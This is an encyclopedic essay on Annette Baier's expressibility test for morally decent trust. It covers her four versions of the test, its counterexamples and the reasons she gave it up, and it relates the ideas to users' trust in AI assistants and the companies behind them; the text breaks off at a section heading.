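# Annette Baier's expressibility test and trust in AI assistants

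## Trust, reliance and AI assistants

The expressibility test is a moral test for relationships of trust that the New Zealand philosopher Annette Baier proposed in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), an article in the journal *Ethics*. Roughly, a relationship passes if the trust would survive each party learning what the other relies on to keep it going. Baier developed the test using the case of a husband who leaves the care of his children to his wife. Since then, hundreds of millions of people have begun to take advice from AI assistants such as ChatGPT and to confide in them, often knowing little about how companies train these systems, where the conversations go or whose interests the answers serve. The test is relevant to that trust too, but applying it requires knowing what Baier meant by trust, which is narrower than the everyday sense in one way and much wider in another.

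### Why Baier looked at unequal relationships

Baier (1929–2012) was a feminist and a scholar of David Hume. She joined the University of Pittsburgh in 1973 and retired to New Zealand in 1995 (University Times, *Obituary*, 2012). In *Annette Baier 1929-2012*, her colleagues at the University of Otago wrote that putting trust at the centre of moral philosophy was perhaps her biggest achievement. They added that, as a young lecturer on her way to a post in Auckland, she became pregnant, hid the pregnancy under her academic robes and gave the child up for adoption, and that this fed her feminism.

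Baier found very little moral theory about trust. Plato expects the citizens of his ideal state to trust their rulers but never discusses what that trust involves. Later philosophers wrote about trust in God, in governments and above all in contracts. A contract suits two adults of roughly equal power, who can each refuse the deal and penalize the other for breaking it. It is a poor fit for small children, servants, or wives in the centuries when a woman's property and work passed to her husband at marriage, leaving her little to promise. Yet such people trusted others all the time, and others trusted them. Slaves, for example, cooked their owners' food, and wives brought up their husbands' heirs.

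Baier suggested that the gap arose because the great moral theorists were nearly all men who had few adult dealings with women, and so took as their model the "cool, distanced relations between more or less free and equal adult strangers". This is a guess about biography, and she said it needed more defence than she gave it. Her point about contracts holds without it, because if most of the trust in a human life is between stronger and weaker people, a morality written for equals leaves most of that trust out.

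Baier also denied that trust is always good. Exploitation and conspiracy, like friendship, do better among people who trust one another, and a wife or a worker may be right to withhold trust or even betray it. She therefore wanted a way to tell decent trust from rotten trust.

### What separates trust from reliance

People rely on many things that they do not trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, in which a shelf gives way and the vase on it breaks. The owner may well be disappointed, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed by the shelf. If a friend repeated her secret, it would make sense for her to feel betrayed.

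We can also rely on people the way we rely on a shelf. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. Baier observes that if he had slept in one day, they would have got the time wrong but had no grievance against him. A blackmailer relies on his victim's fear, and a comedian on the audience's sense of humour, without trusting them. On Baier's account, trusting someone means relying on their goodwill, rather than on their habits, their fear or some motive that has nothing to do with the truster.

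One of Baier's cases shows that people can rely on others without trusting them, and can also do both at once. Someone poisons food on the shelves of a local shop. Customers who have stopped trusting the people around them may still rely on the shop, because they may have nowhere else to buy food, and on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners. They can rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him careful. They can also trust him to want his customers unharmed, at least, Baier adds, as long as he can satisfy that wish without cutting into those profits.

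Counting on someone's goodwill leaves a person exposed to its limits, so Baier first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to their lack of goodwill. In her later, fuller definition, to trust others is to rely on their competence and willingness to look after, and not to harm, something one cares about and has left in their care. Trust is therefore a three-part relation in which A trusts B with C, where C may be a child, a reputation, a secret or a blocked drain.

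People let others near the things they value because nobody can look after everything alone, and anyone well placed to look after a thing is also well placed to damage it. Looking after something takes judgement, so the truster has to give the other person some freedom to decide how to do it. Baier calls this discretionary power, and even simple errands involve it. A parent who sends a child to post a letter trusts him to bring it home if the mailbox is sealed, instead of leaving it on the ledge. Normal people learn the limits of this power without instruction. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has overstepped them, however kindly she meant it. A friend who hears about one's troubles may decide how to respond, and perhaps whom to tell, but she has not been trusted to manage one's affairs.

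Discretion also makes trust risky. A surgeon or a plumber who does harm, through carelessness or on purpose, can pass it off as an honest decision that turned out badly, keep the patient's or customer's trust, and go on to do more. The truster is therefore most exposed to harm she has not noticed yet. She could protect herself by watching every move, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* points out that, past some threshold, the more she monitors and constrains the other person, the less she is trusting them.

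Goodwill is the most disputed part of Baier's account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists objections to it, including that people seem to trust strangers without supposing that strangers wish them well, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Hawley replaces goodwill with commitment. In her example, a person whose colleague always happens to bring too much lunch and shares the leftovers merely relies on the colleague. Once they have agreed to eat together, that person can fairly feel let down when the colleague brings nothing.

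Baier can partly answer the first two objections. The goodwill she has in mind may be minimal, like that of a fellow reader in a deserted library who is looking for books and not for victims, and the trickster leaves nothing of his own in the victim's care. The first answer has a drawback, though. Karen Jones, who once defended a goodwill theory herself, came to think that a goodwill broad enough to cover every case is "a meaningless catchall" for any positive motive. Baier's sense of the word works best where the question is whether someone would put the truster's good ahead of a competing interest of their own, as it nearly always is in the relationships discussed below.

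### Trust that nobody chose

Contracts are attractive because people enter them on purpose. Most trust does not start that way, and Baier's notion of trust is wider than the ordinary one because it includes trust that nobody decided to give, such as an infant's when it takes milk from its mother. Baier thinks some trust of this kind must be inborn, since a creature that refused all food from others would not survive, and that it makes later trust possible. Trust is far easier to keep up than to start. An adult who is told "Trust me!" cannot do so at will; she either trusts the speaker already or wants a reason to. Promises are an exception, a clever social invention that lets strangers trust each other on one stated matter for a limited time.

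The relationship between infant and parent is about as unequal as relationships get, but the parent is also vulnerable to the child, increasingly so as the child grows. Once the child is old enough to have reasons to trust the parent, the best reason is the parent's love, which makes the child's good the parent's good too.

Adults also trust without choosing to or noticing that they do. Baier's example is the plumber whom the municipal drainage authority sends to clear her drains. She lets him into the basement without a contract, and it does not occur to her to make him agree not to plant explosives there. She could not list the methods he may use, because only a competent plumber could compile that list. She takes his skill and his lack of ill will for granted. People mostly become aware of such trust when something damages it, much as they notice air when it is "scarce or polluted". Baier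 also allows that people can trust unconsciously, and that the trusted party may not have invited the trust or may not know about it.

### The companies behind an assistant, and what users bring to it

An AI assistant is a chatbot, a program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types or says. It runs on a language model, a system that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. The model's makers then train it further to hold useful conversations.

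The provider is the company that trains the model and offers it to the public or to other businesses, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, Google with Gemini and Anthropic with Claude. An operator is a business that builds its own product on a provider's model. For example, a bank might put an assistant on its website and write standing instructions about which subjects to avoid, which accounts to mention and what tone to take. The user is the person talking to the assistant, who usually sees neither these instructions nor the provider's name. When someone opens ChatGPT directly, OpenAI is both provider and operator. Companion apps, which companies sell as a friend, partner or confidant, may run on the seller's own model or on another company's.

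The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that, by OpenAI's own count, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026, up from a billion in August. Independent surveys are narrower in scope. Pew Research Center's *Why Don’t Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026) reports that 49% of US adults, and 66% of those under 30, ever use a chatbot, based on a February 2026 survey.

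People bring both trivial and serious matters to AI chatbots. In a poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, 32% of American adults had turned to a chatbot for health information within a year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). They ask chatbots to explain laboratory results and sometimes to help them diagnose themselves, and nearly all of those who use chatbots for health find the information helpful (Yam, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026). In a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, 34% had used a chatbot for mental health support, and 27% of all respondents had done so within the previous month. These recent users were about twice as likely as others to have symptoms of depression (HealthDay, *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help*, 2026). By contrast, only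 8% of adults were using chatbots to find out about the 2026 midterm elections (Pew Research Center, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, 2026).

Americans who never use chatbots give reasons that fit Baier's definition of trust fairly well. Of this group, 76% told Pew Research Center that they don't trust chatbots to give accurate information, which is a doubt about competence, and 79% said they worry about how their personal information will be used. This second worry is about somebody's intentions, so better software would not remove it.

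People who use an AI assistant leave it a good deal of discretion. Someone who asks about a lump in her neck cannot specify what a good answer would include, for the same reason that Baier could not instruct her plumber. The assistant may mention one risk and omit another, or send her to a doctor or reassure her, and she will seldom be able to notice what it left out. Newer products extend this discretion to actions. OpenAI's agent Dots can use a computer and connected apps to prepare documents, write software or track prices on its own, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026), a Russian report based on one by Bloomberg.

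Users may not think of any of this as trust. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements about as much on the advice of either. This could be mere reliance on a source they think accurate, rather than trust. But it suggests that asking people whether they trust an assistant is a poor way to find out how much they depend on it.

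Philosophers disagree on whether anyone can trust software. Some hold that trust needs a party capable of goodwill or commitment, so that trust in AI is "conceptual nonsense", as Everett and colleagues report. Others have developed accounts of trust that cover AI systems, and *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff 2023) also sets out their side of the debate. Ordinary speakers find it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This section need not settle the dispute, because a company provides the software, whether users trust the company or the software itself. Baier wrote her definition to cover firms as well as people, and Jones, who thinks one can trust only things that have wills, counts firms among them.

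## How Baier's test works

Since trust can be rotten, Baier held that breaking it is no more wrong in itself than breaking a silence, unless there is reason to believe that most familiar kinds of trust are morally sound. One therefore has to ask whether each particular kind of trust deserves to continue. As her example, Baier chose the trust that spouses place in each other to care for their children, and she warned that her treatment would be sketchy and oversimplified.

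### A husband, a wife and their children

An old-fashioned father leaves the daily care of his young children to their mother and accepts her moment-to-moment decisions about what they need. Baier first considers when it is sensible for him to do this, before turning to morality.

The husband's trust in his wife is sensible if both want the children to do well and broadly agree on how to achieve that. If they disagree, his trust is still sensible if he has reason to think she knows better, and he should then defer to her, as Baier defers to her plumber. He need not understand or like everything his wife does, as long as he has reason to believe she is using her freedom to look after the things he cares about.

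A husband would be foolish to trust his wife with their children if he had evidence that her aims for them differed from his. Baier imagines him starting to suspect that his wife is bringing up the daughters as "patriarch-toppling Amazons" and the sons to undermine their father's values. He will then sensibly stop trusting her and send the children to carefully chosen female relatives or to boarding school. He may have no doubt that she loves the children, and she may be doing all this for their sake. But he worries that her idea of their good conflicts with his and that she will sacrifice his concerns to it. Baier concludes that trust is rational when the truster has no reason to suspect that the other person has strong motives that conflict with trustworthiness as the truster sees it. A husband can meet that standard whatever he wants for his children, so even a tyrannical husband can trust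 sensibly.

Trust can be sensible even when he does have such suspicions. Suppose that his wife would lose her income and her children if he caught her working against him, and that he is confident this will keep her in line. Baier thinks he can sensibly go on trusting her while watching her more closely. In this version, his wife has mixed motives, including some sympathy with his aims, so he is not counting on fear alone. If he came to believe that only fear kept her at her duties, he would no longer be trusting her but merely relying on his power to punish. It would then be sensible for him to take away nearly all her discretionary power, because she could use it to work secretly to change who holds the power in the marriage. Threats deter only the breaches he is likely to discover, so he has to trust her to some degree as long as he leaves her any decisions to make.

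It is sensible for the wife to keep her husband's trust as long as she would lose more by breaking it than she could gain. She may stand to lose their love for each other and their shared hopes for the children. Or she may stand to lose little more than her financial support, or her physical safety if he is likely to turn violent when he finds out.

Two people can therefore sensibly go on trusting each other while each suspects that the other would do harm if there were no consequences. The arrangement lasts as long as the wife hides her breaches well, or the husband keeps the upper hand, or both. It becomes unstable if she uses what she hides to make herself stronger, or if he punishes her often. Baier judges that "something is morally rotten" in such a relationship, however prudent the two people are. This does not settle who is at fault. A husband who relies partly on his whip or his control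 of the purse may have no moral right to go on expecting loyalty, and Baier leaves open whether a wife who hides what she is doing is within her rights.

The relationship can be rotten even if the husband relies only partly on fear. The philosopher Adrian Piper, in *Baier's Hume*, summarises the argument as condemning a relationship in which the truster must rely solely on threats or pressure, but Baier's own condition is easier to meet. A husband who relied solely on threats would not be trusting his wife at all, and Baier is interested in couples who still have some real trust, with fear making up the shortfall. In *Trust*, her 1991 Tanner Lectures at Princeton, Baier reverses the roles. A wife counts on her husband to be faithful, but only because she controls the money and he knows that she has reliable spies. She may seem to trust him, but she is relying on an unspoken threat.

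### Four versions of the test

Baier states her test four times in five pages, each time a little differently. The first version concerns only threats and concealment. A trust relationship is decent if it can continue without successful threats against the trusted party and without her successfully covering up breaches of trust. A relationship can pass even if the truster has the power to threaten the trusted party. For example, a husband may control all the money, but the couple passes if his wife would be just as trustworthy if he didn't.

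This version is too permissive. A husband might never threaten his wife, and she might hide nothing from him, while he counted on her servile devotion or on her not being clever enough to see that he was exploiting her. Baier therefore looked for what threats and concealment have in common, and found that relying on either upsets the relationship once the other person learns of it. If the husband learns that his wife depends on hiding things from him, he will start looking, and the hiding will probably fail. The wife presumably knows already that her husband could punish her, but she may not know that he is counting on her fear. If she learns this, and has normal pride, she will look for ways to use the decisions he leaves to her to make herself safer from him. Baier calls her test an expressibility test because it depends on whether the two of them could put into words what each relies on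 in the other.

In her second, more general version, a trust relationship is morally bad to the extent that either party relies on qualities in the other that would be "weakened by the knowledge that the other relies on them". One person may, for example, count on the other's fear, devotion or gullibility to keep the relationship going. The test applies to both spouses. If the wife counts on charming her husband into forgiving her breaches of trust, she is relying on his gullibility, and learning this will help make him less gullible. The test also allows for degrees, since a husband may count mostly on his wife's love and a little on her fear.

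Near the end of the article, Baier offers a third version, in which a trust relationship must be able to "survive awareness by each party" of what the other relies on. The relationship now has to survive, rather than the quality. Usually both survive or neither does, but one can survive without the other.

Suppose a man leaves the care of his elderly mother to his sister and counts on her being too timid to ask him to share the work. When she finds out, she becomes less timid with him, but she keeps looking after their mother because she has done so for nine years and is used to it. The arrangement was bad by the second version of the test, because the timidity he relied on has weakened, but it looks decent by the third, because the arrangement has survived.

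Now suppose he was counting on his sister's love for their mother. When she learns this, she loves their mother no less, but she is so angry with him for planning around it that she moves their mother into her own house and stops speaking to him. The quality he relied on is intact but his relationship with his sister is over, so the relationship passes the second version of the test and fails the third.

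Baier does not discuss such cases. She seems to have expected one effect to follow from the other: the knowledge weakens the quality, the weaker quality leads to abuse of trust, and the abuse eventually destroys the relationship. That sequence does not hold when something other than the relied-on quality determines whether people stay. In the first case, one could reply that the sister's care has survived but her brother's trust has not, or should not have, since he can now count only on her habits, as Kant's neighbours counted on his. On that reading, the arrangement fails the third version too. A similar reply is harder to make in the second case. Love is a good thing to rely on, but the sister resents that her brother used hers to get out of his share of the work. She leaves because that is unfair, whether or not her love is fragile.

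Each version therefore misses something. Survival alone is a risky test when one party is poor, dependent or has nowhere else to go, because that person may stay even after learning the worst. Anyone applying the test in such cases also needs to examine the quality being relied on.

Trust that survives the test can still change. Baier assumes that some kinds of trust are healthy when they keep going, and others when they grow through small shifts in how much one person leaves to the other. A couple who talk honestly about why each relies on the other, and then divide the care of the children differently, have changed their trust without breaking it. Baier adds drily that some people enjoy breaking trust, and that those who like dramatic betrayals need trust to betray and may well prefer the immoral kind.

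Jackson's (1996) doctoral dissertation, *A Philosophical Exploration of Trust*, uses the third version. His example is a chauvinist husband who is confident that his wife will pass on his view of the world to their children because he believes she is too stupid to see what it implies. She would be disgusted to learn this, and the relationship would not survive it. Jackson takes that as good but not conclusive grounds for saying that she may secretly teach the children otherwise. The case also shows another difference between the versions. If the wife is not stupid, the husband is relying on a quality she does not have, so learning this cannot weaken that quality, though it can still end the marriage.

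The fourth version returns to Baier's definition of trust as leaving something in another's care. On this version, trust is decent only if each party's reasons for relying on the other "could in principle also be entrusted" to that other. This treats knowledge of those reasons as another valuable thing to entrust. Sharing it is risky, because a wife who knows exactly why her husband trusts her also knows what she would have to fake. In a good marriage he can still tell her, and Baier thinks that their both knowing is itself a good, but in a bad marriage telling her would endanger the other things he has left in her care.

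The test says "in principle" because some parties could never take part in the exchange. A baby cannot reflect on why its mother feeds it, but Baier thinks that trust between infants and parents could in principle pass. The words "only if" make passing the test a requirement for decent trust, but a relationship could pass and still be bad for some other reason. Piper treats the test as a guarantee that any relationship which can survive mutual awareness is morally sound. Baier's next sentence gives this reading some support by calling trust "above suspicion" to the extent that mutual knowledge can accompany it. But she also says that she does not claim hers is the only test, which better fits reading it as only a requirement.

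After the fourth version, Baier quotes the half of a Latin line from Tacitus that is about saying what one thinks. The full line, which Hume had printed on the title page of his *Treatise*, is about the rare good fortune of times when one may think what one likes and say what one thinks.

### Which qualities survive exposure

Baier sorts relied-on qualities into three groups according to what usually happens when a person learns that someone else is counting on them.

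Love, concern for a shared good and professional pride normally survive the discovery that someone is relying on them, and the discovery is more likely to strengthen them than to undermine them. A plumber who discovers that a customer relies on his pride in his work has received a compliment and has one more reason to do the job well.

Baier says that fear, ignorance, stupidity, blindness and gullibility normally do not survive the knowledge that the other party relies on them. This knowledge affects them in different ways. It weakens gullibility directly, because it is hard to go on being fooled by someone who one knows is counting on it. Fear need not shrink at all when a wife learns that her husband depends on it, but she now has a motive to escape. Whether she acts on that motive depends on her pride and on whether she has any means of escape. Baier's claim is therefore less secure for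 fear than for gullibility.

The remaining group includes good nature, detachment, inattention, generosity, forgivingness and sexual bondage to the other person. These may well survive, especially if both parties have them in equal measure. Two friends lose nothing by knowing that they can count on each other's forgiveness. But a woman who learns that her colleagues count on her to cover their shifts and would never cover hers may stop being generous.

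Some people are also slow to notice that others are taking advantage of their good nature, and some notice and do not much mind. Baier deals with this by assuming that a normal human psychology exists and that it includes enough of what Plato called *thumos*, the spirited part of the soul that makes people angry when others wrong them. She admits that if this is false, "all sorts of horrendous forms of trust may pass" her test, but she offers no evidence that it is true. Her standard is thus how a person of ordinary pride would react, and this wife may react differently after twenty years with her husband.

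### Police, spies and acceptable ignorance

Relying on something in the second group is sometimes acceptable. Baier says that her test is noncommittal about which kinds of reliance people will accept, and that this varies with what is at stake and with the parties' other relationships with each other. She gives examples in which relying on fear or ignorance is acceptable.

People trust the police to do their job effectively, and they trust one another to refrain from open crime. Both kinds of trust depend partly on fear of arrest. Without it, people would trust the police less and be more nervous of their neighbours. A man who learns that the woman next door relies partly on his fear of prison, as well as on his decency, is unlikely to feel insulted. One likely reason is that he relies on her fear in the same way. Another is that she does not threaten him herself, whereas the husband in Baier's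 marriage both makes the threat and profits from it.

Baier's example of acceptable ignorance is national security. Intelligence officers keep secrets from the public and rely on the public not knowing them. Baier thinks citizens can be aware of this without trusting the officers any less. They learn that there are secrets without learning the secrets themselves, and they have no cause to resent the secrecy because it is part of the work they trust the officers to do. The exploited wife, by contrast, is ignorant of the exploitation itself, so she cannot learn that her husband relies on her ignorance without learning that he exploits her.

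The example is harder for the test if an officer hides an abuse among the legitimate secrets. He too relies on the public's ignorance, and citizens who know only that secrets exist cannot tell him from an officer who keeps only legitimate ones. Whether he passes depends on how specifically we describe what he relies on. Citizens may well accept that officers rely on their "not knowing classified matters", but they would not accept that this officer relies on their not knowing that he spies on his former wife. Baier does not say how specific the description has to be, but he fails the test only if it is specific.

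### What the test does not require

Baier asks what would happen to a quality, or a relationship, if each party knew what the other was relying on. The parties don't need to have this conversation, and Baier had doubts about raising the question with couples who are getting on well.

The parties also do not have to spell out what they are trusting each other to do. The husband need not list everything that caring for a child involves, and he could not if he tried. Baier thought trust would be far less useful if it covered only services that people can specify in advance. The test requires that each party's reliance on the other's state of mind be able to survive being made explicit.

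Baier describes the test as a check on the goodness of the two parties' will towards each other, given what they know of each other's psychology. It covers only half of what trust involves, because trusting someone also means relying on their competence. Two parents can love each other and know exactly why each relies on the other, yet still look after their children badly.

Early in the article, Baier also suggested that proper trust should survive both parties becoming aware of it, and that the trusted person should have had some chance to accept or refuse it. The first condition became the test. She did not develop the second, which none of the four versions includes, although people can be trusted with things they never agreed to look after, as wives often were.

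### Is this contract theory again?

A reader for *Ethics* objected that applying the test means treating every trust relationship as a hypothetical contract and spelling out all its terms to see whether it is acceptable. This would be a problem for Baier, because much of her article criticizes moral philosophers for treating too many relationships as contracts.

Baier replies that expressibility tests are not exclusive to contract theorists, and that she and they make different things explicit. The contract theorist assumes that each party is out for their own interest and spells out the goods and services that each will get. Baier leaves the services vague and the motives open. She requires only that the motives, so far as they depend on something in the other person, survive that person's knowing it. Real contracts do not spell out this kind of dependence. A contract for the sale of a house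 states the price and the date, but not that the buyer is counting on the seller's being desperate for money.

Baier grants that her test generalises the rule that a contract is not valid if one party got the other to sign by fraud or duress. Fraud and duress are ways of relying on someone's ignorance or fear after deliberately producing it. Her test also covers relationships that nobody entered by agreement, and ignorance and fear that the other party did not cause but merely finds convenient. She adds that contract theorists who want to see trust as an exchange may think of each person's confident reliance as a response to the other's motives. But this exchange is not voluntary as a contract is, and it does not presuppose that the two are equals in need or power.

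This reply answers the reader's specific objection, but Baier was less sure that she had escaped contract theory altogether, because her test still applies to relationships between two parties at a time. By the 1991 Tanner Lectures she was calling it her "erstwhile" test.

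## Cases the test gets wrong, and why Baier gave it up

A bad relationship may pass Baier's test, and a decent one may fail it. Other philosophers have offered possible examples of both. Baier had already admitted several of the test's weaknesses in the article that introduced it, and in 1991 she withdrew it for another reason, that people know too little about their own motives.

### Baier's own doubts

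Baier's test takes two parties at a time, so it leaves out everyone else they deal with. But what one person can sensibly trust another with depends on whom else each of them trusts and distrusts. Baier called this omission a defect, and she saw no way to use the test except on one relationship after another.

The test can miss harm to people outside the relationship, as an example from Baier's Tanner Lectures shows. She imagines that her postman, who has always brought letters to her door, starts leaving them at the end of the long drive she shares with two neighbours. A neighbour's wolfhound has bitten him, so she forgives him. Then everyone else who delivers to her does the same, bitten or not, and they carry on after the dog and its owners have moved away. They seem to have learned that she does not complain, and she expects that they will soon treat the neighbours the same way. If the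 postman counts on her good nature, and she knows this and does not mind, their relationship passes the test even though the neighbours lose by it.

The omission is more serious where a whole society is unjust. Baier wrote that people whose position sets their interests against those of the powerful may be wise to entrust the powerful with nothing. But such people usually can't keep what they value out of the powerful's reach, so they have to act as if they trusted them. Even showing distrust can take courage. She thought her test could at least justify their breaking away.

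The test is also hard to apply to brief encounters. A woman who walks past a stranger in the library trusts him not to attack her, but he may not know this, and the encounter is over in half a minute. It makes little sense to ask whether their relationship would survive an exchange of reasons. Generations that never meet also depend on trust. Baier admitted that she had concentrated on relationships of medium length. She did not have a test for the whole network of trust, but she suspected that one covering the right stretch of time would also take care of the very short and very long cases.

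Her last doubt was that using the test could itself damage trust. Trust, she wrote, is "a fragile plant, which may not endure inspection of its roots", even when the roots are healthy. A couple may have good reasons for trusting each other and would be glad to learn them if they could do so all at once, but finding out takes time and can be painful. For example, a woman might ask her partner why he never looks at her bank statements. He wonders why she is asking, and a month later they are checking each other's statements. Baier therefore thought it might be wiser to use the test only where some distrust already exists, though she called this "a very risky bet" on the justice of the relationships one happens to live in.

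The bet is riskiest for the people who most need the test. If a husband relies on his wife not knowing that he exploits her, she probably feels no distrust, so nothing prompts her to use the test. The danger of inspection is a reason to use the test cautiously, but it does not show that the test's verdicts are wrong. A marriage meets Baier's standard if it would survive the spouses' knowledge of what each relies on in the other, even if it would not survive their search for that knowledge. The counterexamples below challenge the standard itself.

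### Criminals who trust each other and victims who do not mind

One of Rodger Jackson's counterexamples comes from organised crime. He cites the sociologist Diego Gambetta, whose work shows that the Mafia may promote distrust in the surrounding community while trust within each "family" helps its business run smoothly. Jackson thinks the same is probably true of the Ku Klux Klan. Two members of a crime family may rely on each other's loyalty and courage, and each would be pleased to learn that the other relies on him, much as Baier's plumber would be pleased to learn that customers rely on his pride in his work. Their relationship passes the test, although it makes extortion and murder possible.

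The example works only if the criminals trust each other willingly. If a gang stays together because informers are punished, its members are relying at least partly on each other's fear. But criminals can be fond of each other, so the example stands.

Baier has a reply. The test is meant to check only the two parties' goodwill towards each other, and two gangsters may have plenty of that. On this reply, the test is right about how the gangsters treat each other but does not cover how they treat shopkeepers.

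This reply makes the test less useful for Baier's purpose, which was to find out when trust is decent and "so properly preserved". A member of the family who is thinking of going to the police wants to know whether he should preserve his friends' trust in him, and he cannot find out from the test. If passing it guaranteed moral soundness, as Piper thinks it does, he ought to stay loyal to them. Jackson's example is a good reason to reject Piper's reading and treat passing the test as only a requirement.

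Baier foresaw the other kind of false pass, the contented victim. Suppose a woman hands her wages to her husband and does all the housework, and he relies on her believing that this is what wives are for. When he tells her that he relies on this belief, she agrees with it and is pleased that he has noticed. Each now knows what the other relies on, and their arrangement stays the same. This wife lacks the pride that Baier assumed people normally have.

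If the test uses the reaction of a woman of normal pride, the marriage fails, since she would object. But then the result no longer depends on whether this couple's trust would survive, and someone has to decide how much pride is normal. Looking at other wives may not settle that question. In a footnote to her Tanner Lectures, Baier suggests that women in her culture may see morality as a check on the caring motives that they "have been trained from childhood to feel and display". If so, most wives' reactions are partly a product of the arrangement that the test is supposed to judge. One would have to ask how much pride a wife ought to have, which is difficult to answer without already having a view about how husbands should treat wives.

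The husband who wrongs his own wife is a worse problem for Baier than the Mafia, whose victims are outsiders. A check on goodwill between two parties ought to catch one of them wronging the other.

### An undercover agent, a neighbour and a boy with fifty pesos

Jackson also has an example that goes the other way. The FBI wants to place an agent inside a vicious gang, so it makes a deal with a member to vouch for him. The others come to trust the agent and tell him their secrets, and he gathers enough evidence to convict them all. The relationship fails the test because he relies on their not knowing who he is, and it would collapse if they found out. Jackson thinks Baier's view has the strange implication that the criminals could then rightly betray the agent, for example by luring him to his death, though it would be wrong for him to betray them.

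That would be strange, but it does not follow from the test. Baier never said that once trust is rotten, either party may do as they like to the other. She left open whether even the frightened wife has a right to deceive her husband. Killing the agent would be wrong regardless of who had trusted whom.

The verdict on the relationship also seems correct. The gang's trust depends on a lie, and the agent doesn't trust the gang in Baier's sense; he relies on its members being easy to fool. The case looks like a false fail because he is doing something good. Like the Mafia example, it shows that how two parties treat each other is a separate question from whether their relationship serves a good purpose.

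The philosopher Philip Pettit describes a more ordinary kind of trust that might fail the test. In *Trust, Reliance and the Internet* (2004), he says that to trust someone in the full sense is to rely on him openly, expecting that this will give him more reason to prove reliable. One may expect this because one thinks he is trustworthy, or because he wants people to think well of him and will want to keep the good opinion that an act of trust conveys. Pettit's earlier article *The Cunning of Trust* (1995) also deals with people who live up to trust partly for the sake of that good opinion.

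Suppose a woman leaves her house keys with a new neighbour while she is away. She hardly knows him, but she noticed how pleased he was when she asked, and she is counting on that. He waters the plants and stays out of her desk, partly because he is decent and partly because he likes being the person she chose. If he learned what she was counting on, he might feel less flattered, because he had thought she was relying on his honesty rather than his vanity. He would want people's good opinion as much as before, but looking after her house would no longer be a way to get it. He may well hand back the keys, even though there was nothing very wrong with the arrangement.

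Baier could reply that the wish for a good name is close to professional pride, which she expects to survive exposure. Almost everybody has this wish and knows that others have it, and she thinks some traits are safer to rely on when both parties share them. Her test also allows for degrees. The neighbour would be insulted to learn that the woman had relied only on his vanity, but much less so to learn that she had thought him decent and had also noticed that he liked being asked. In the Tanner Lectures, Baier doubts that motives like his can be sorted into selfish and unselfish, and asks whether it is egoistic to want the respect of others. Most of Pettit's cases probably pass the test, provided that the truster really has the good opinion that her trust conveys.

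Sometimes, however, she does not have it, and the trust is still a kindness. The philosopher Lars Hertzberg, in *On Being Trusted*, recalls a scene from Luis Buñuel's film *Los olvidados* (1950). Pedro, who is about ten or twelve and has spent most of his life in a brutal street gang, has been sent to a school for young offenders. The principal sends him on an errand with a fifty-peso note and tells him how important it is not to lose it. Given Pedro's past, the principal has every reason to expect him to run off with the money, but thinks the chance of giving him some self-respect is worth the risk. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. Pedro takes it seriously, but a member of his old gang robs him just outside the gates, and he is too ashamed to go back.

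The plan works only if Pedro believes the principal really trusts him, so the principal is relying on Pedro not seeing the gamble. If Pedro learned of it on his way out, he might well keep the money. The relationship therefore fails Baier's test, but it is hard to call it rotten. This is a better example than Jackson's agent of a relationship the test wrongly fails, because the principal means well by the person he misleads.

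In her Tanner Lectures, Baier says that good parents ask a child to trust them now and tell her that one day she will understand why. This suggests a reply, because the 1986 test does not specify when the parties have to be able to bear the knowledge. If it is enough that Pedro could learn the truth at thirty and be grateful, the principal passes. The trouble with this revision is that manipulative people often tell themselves their victims will thank them later, so a prediction of gratitude is weak evidence.

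Hertzberg uses Pedro to support a broader objection. He argues that the more someone's trust rests on outside reasons for expecting good behaviour, the less it is trust, and the less it obliges the other person. Pedro would have had less reason not to let the principal down if he had thought the principal was merely calculating the odds. Baier's test depends on each party's reasons for relying on the other, and Hertzberg thinks this misdescribes a healthy relationship. He parodies Baier by imagining a child who reflects that her parents "probably won't burn down the house, since they live here too", whereas a real child trusts her parents because they are her parents.

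This is partly unfair to Baier. She holds that infants trust without reasons, and that a lack of good grounds for suspicion can be enough to make trust reasonable. Hertzberg quotes this second point but treats it as an inconsistency. People can also rely on something without having reasoned about it, as a child relies on her mother's love. Hertzberg is right, though, that stating one's reasons can alter the trust they support. A man who tells his wife he trusts her because of her good record may be telling the truth, but she may still wish he had put it differently.

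### Could a better test replace it?

Jackson concluded that Baier's test fails because it considers only the two parties' motives towards each other. Whether it is right to break someone's trust also depends on the consequences, the circumstances and what kind of people the parties are. He did not rule out a successful test in future, but he thought any successor would face a dilemma. Baier's test was simple enough to apply, but including everything it left out would mean first settling large questions in ethics, politics and economics.

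He found support in a 1995 *Journal of Philosophy* review of *Moral Prejudices* (1994), which collects Baier's essays on trust. Jackson gives the reviewer's name as John Donne, probably a slip for John Dunn, the political theorist. Baier had hoped someone might test the whole network of trust. The reviewer considered what that would take and wrote that no one alive has "the slightest idea of how to apply any such test".

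This is a fair criticism of Baier's hope for a larger test. It is weaker against the small test, which a person can still use to learn something about a marriage without knowing any economics. Baier's reason for giving up her test is more damaging, because it also applies to what people can know about their marriages.

### The footnote of 1991

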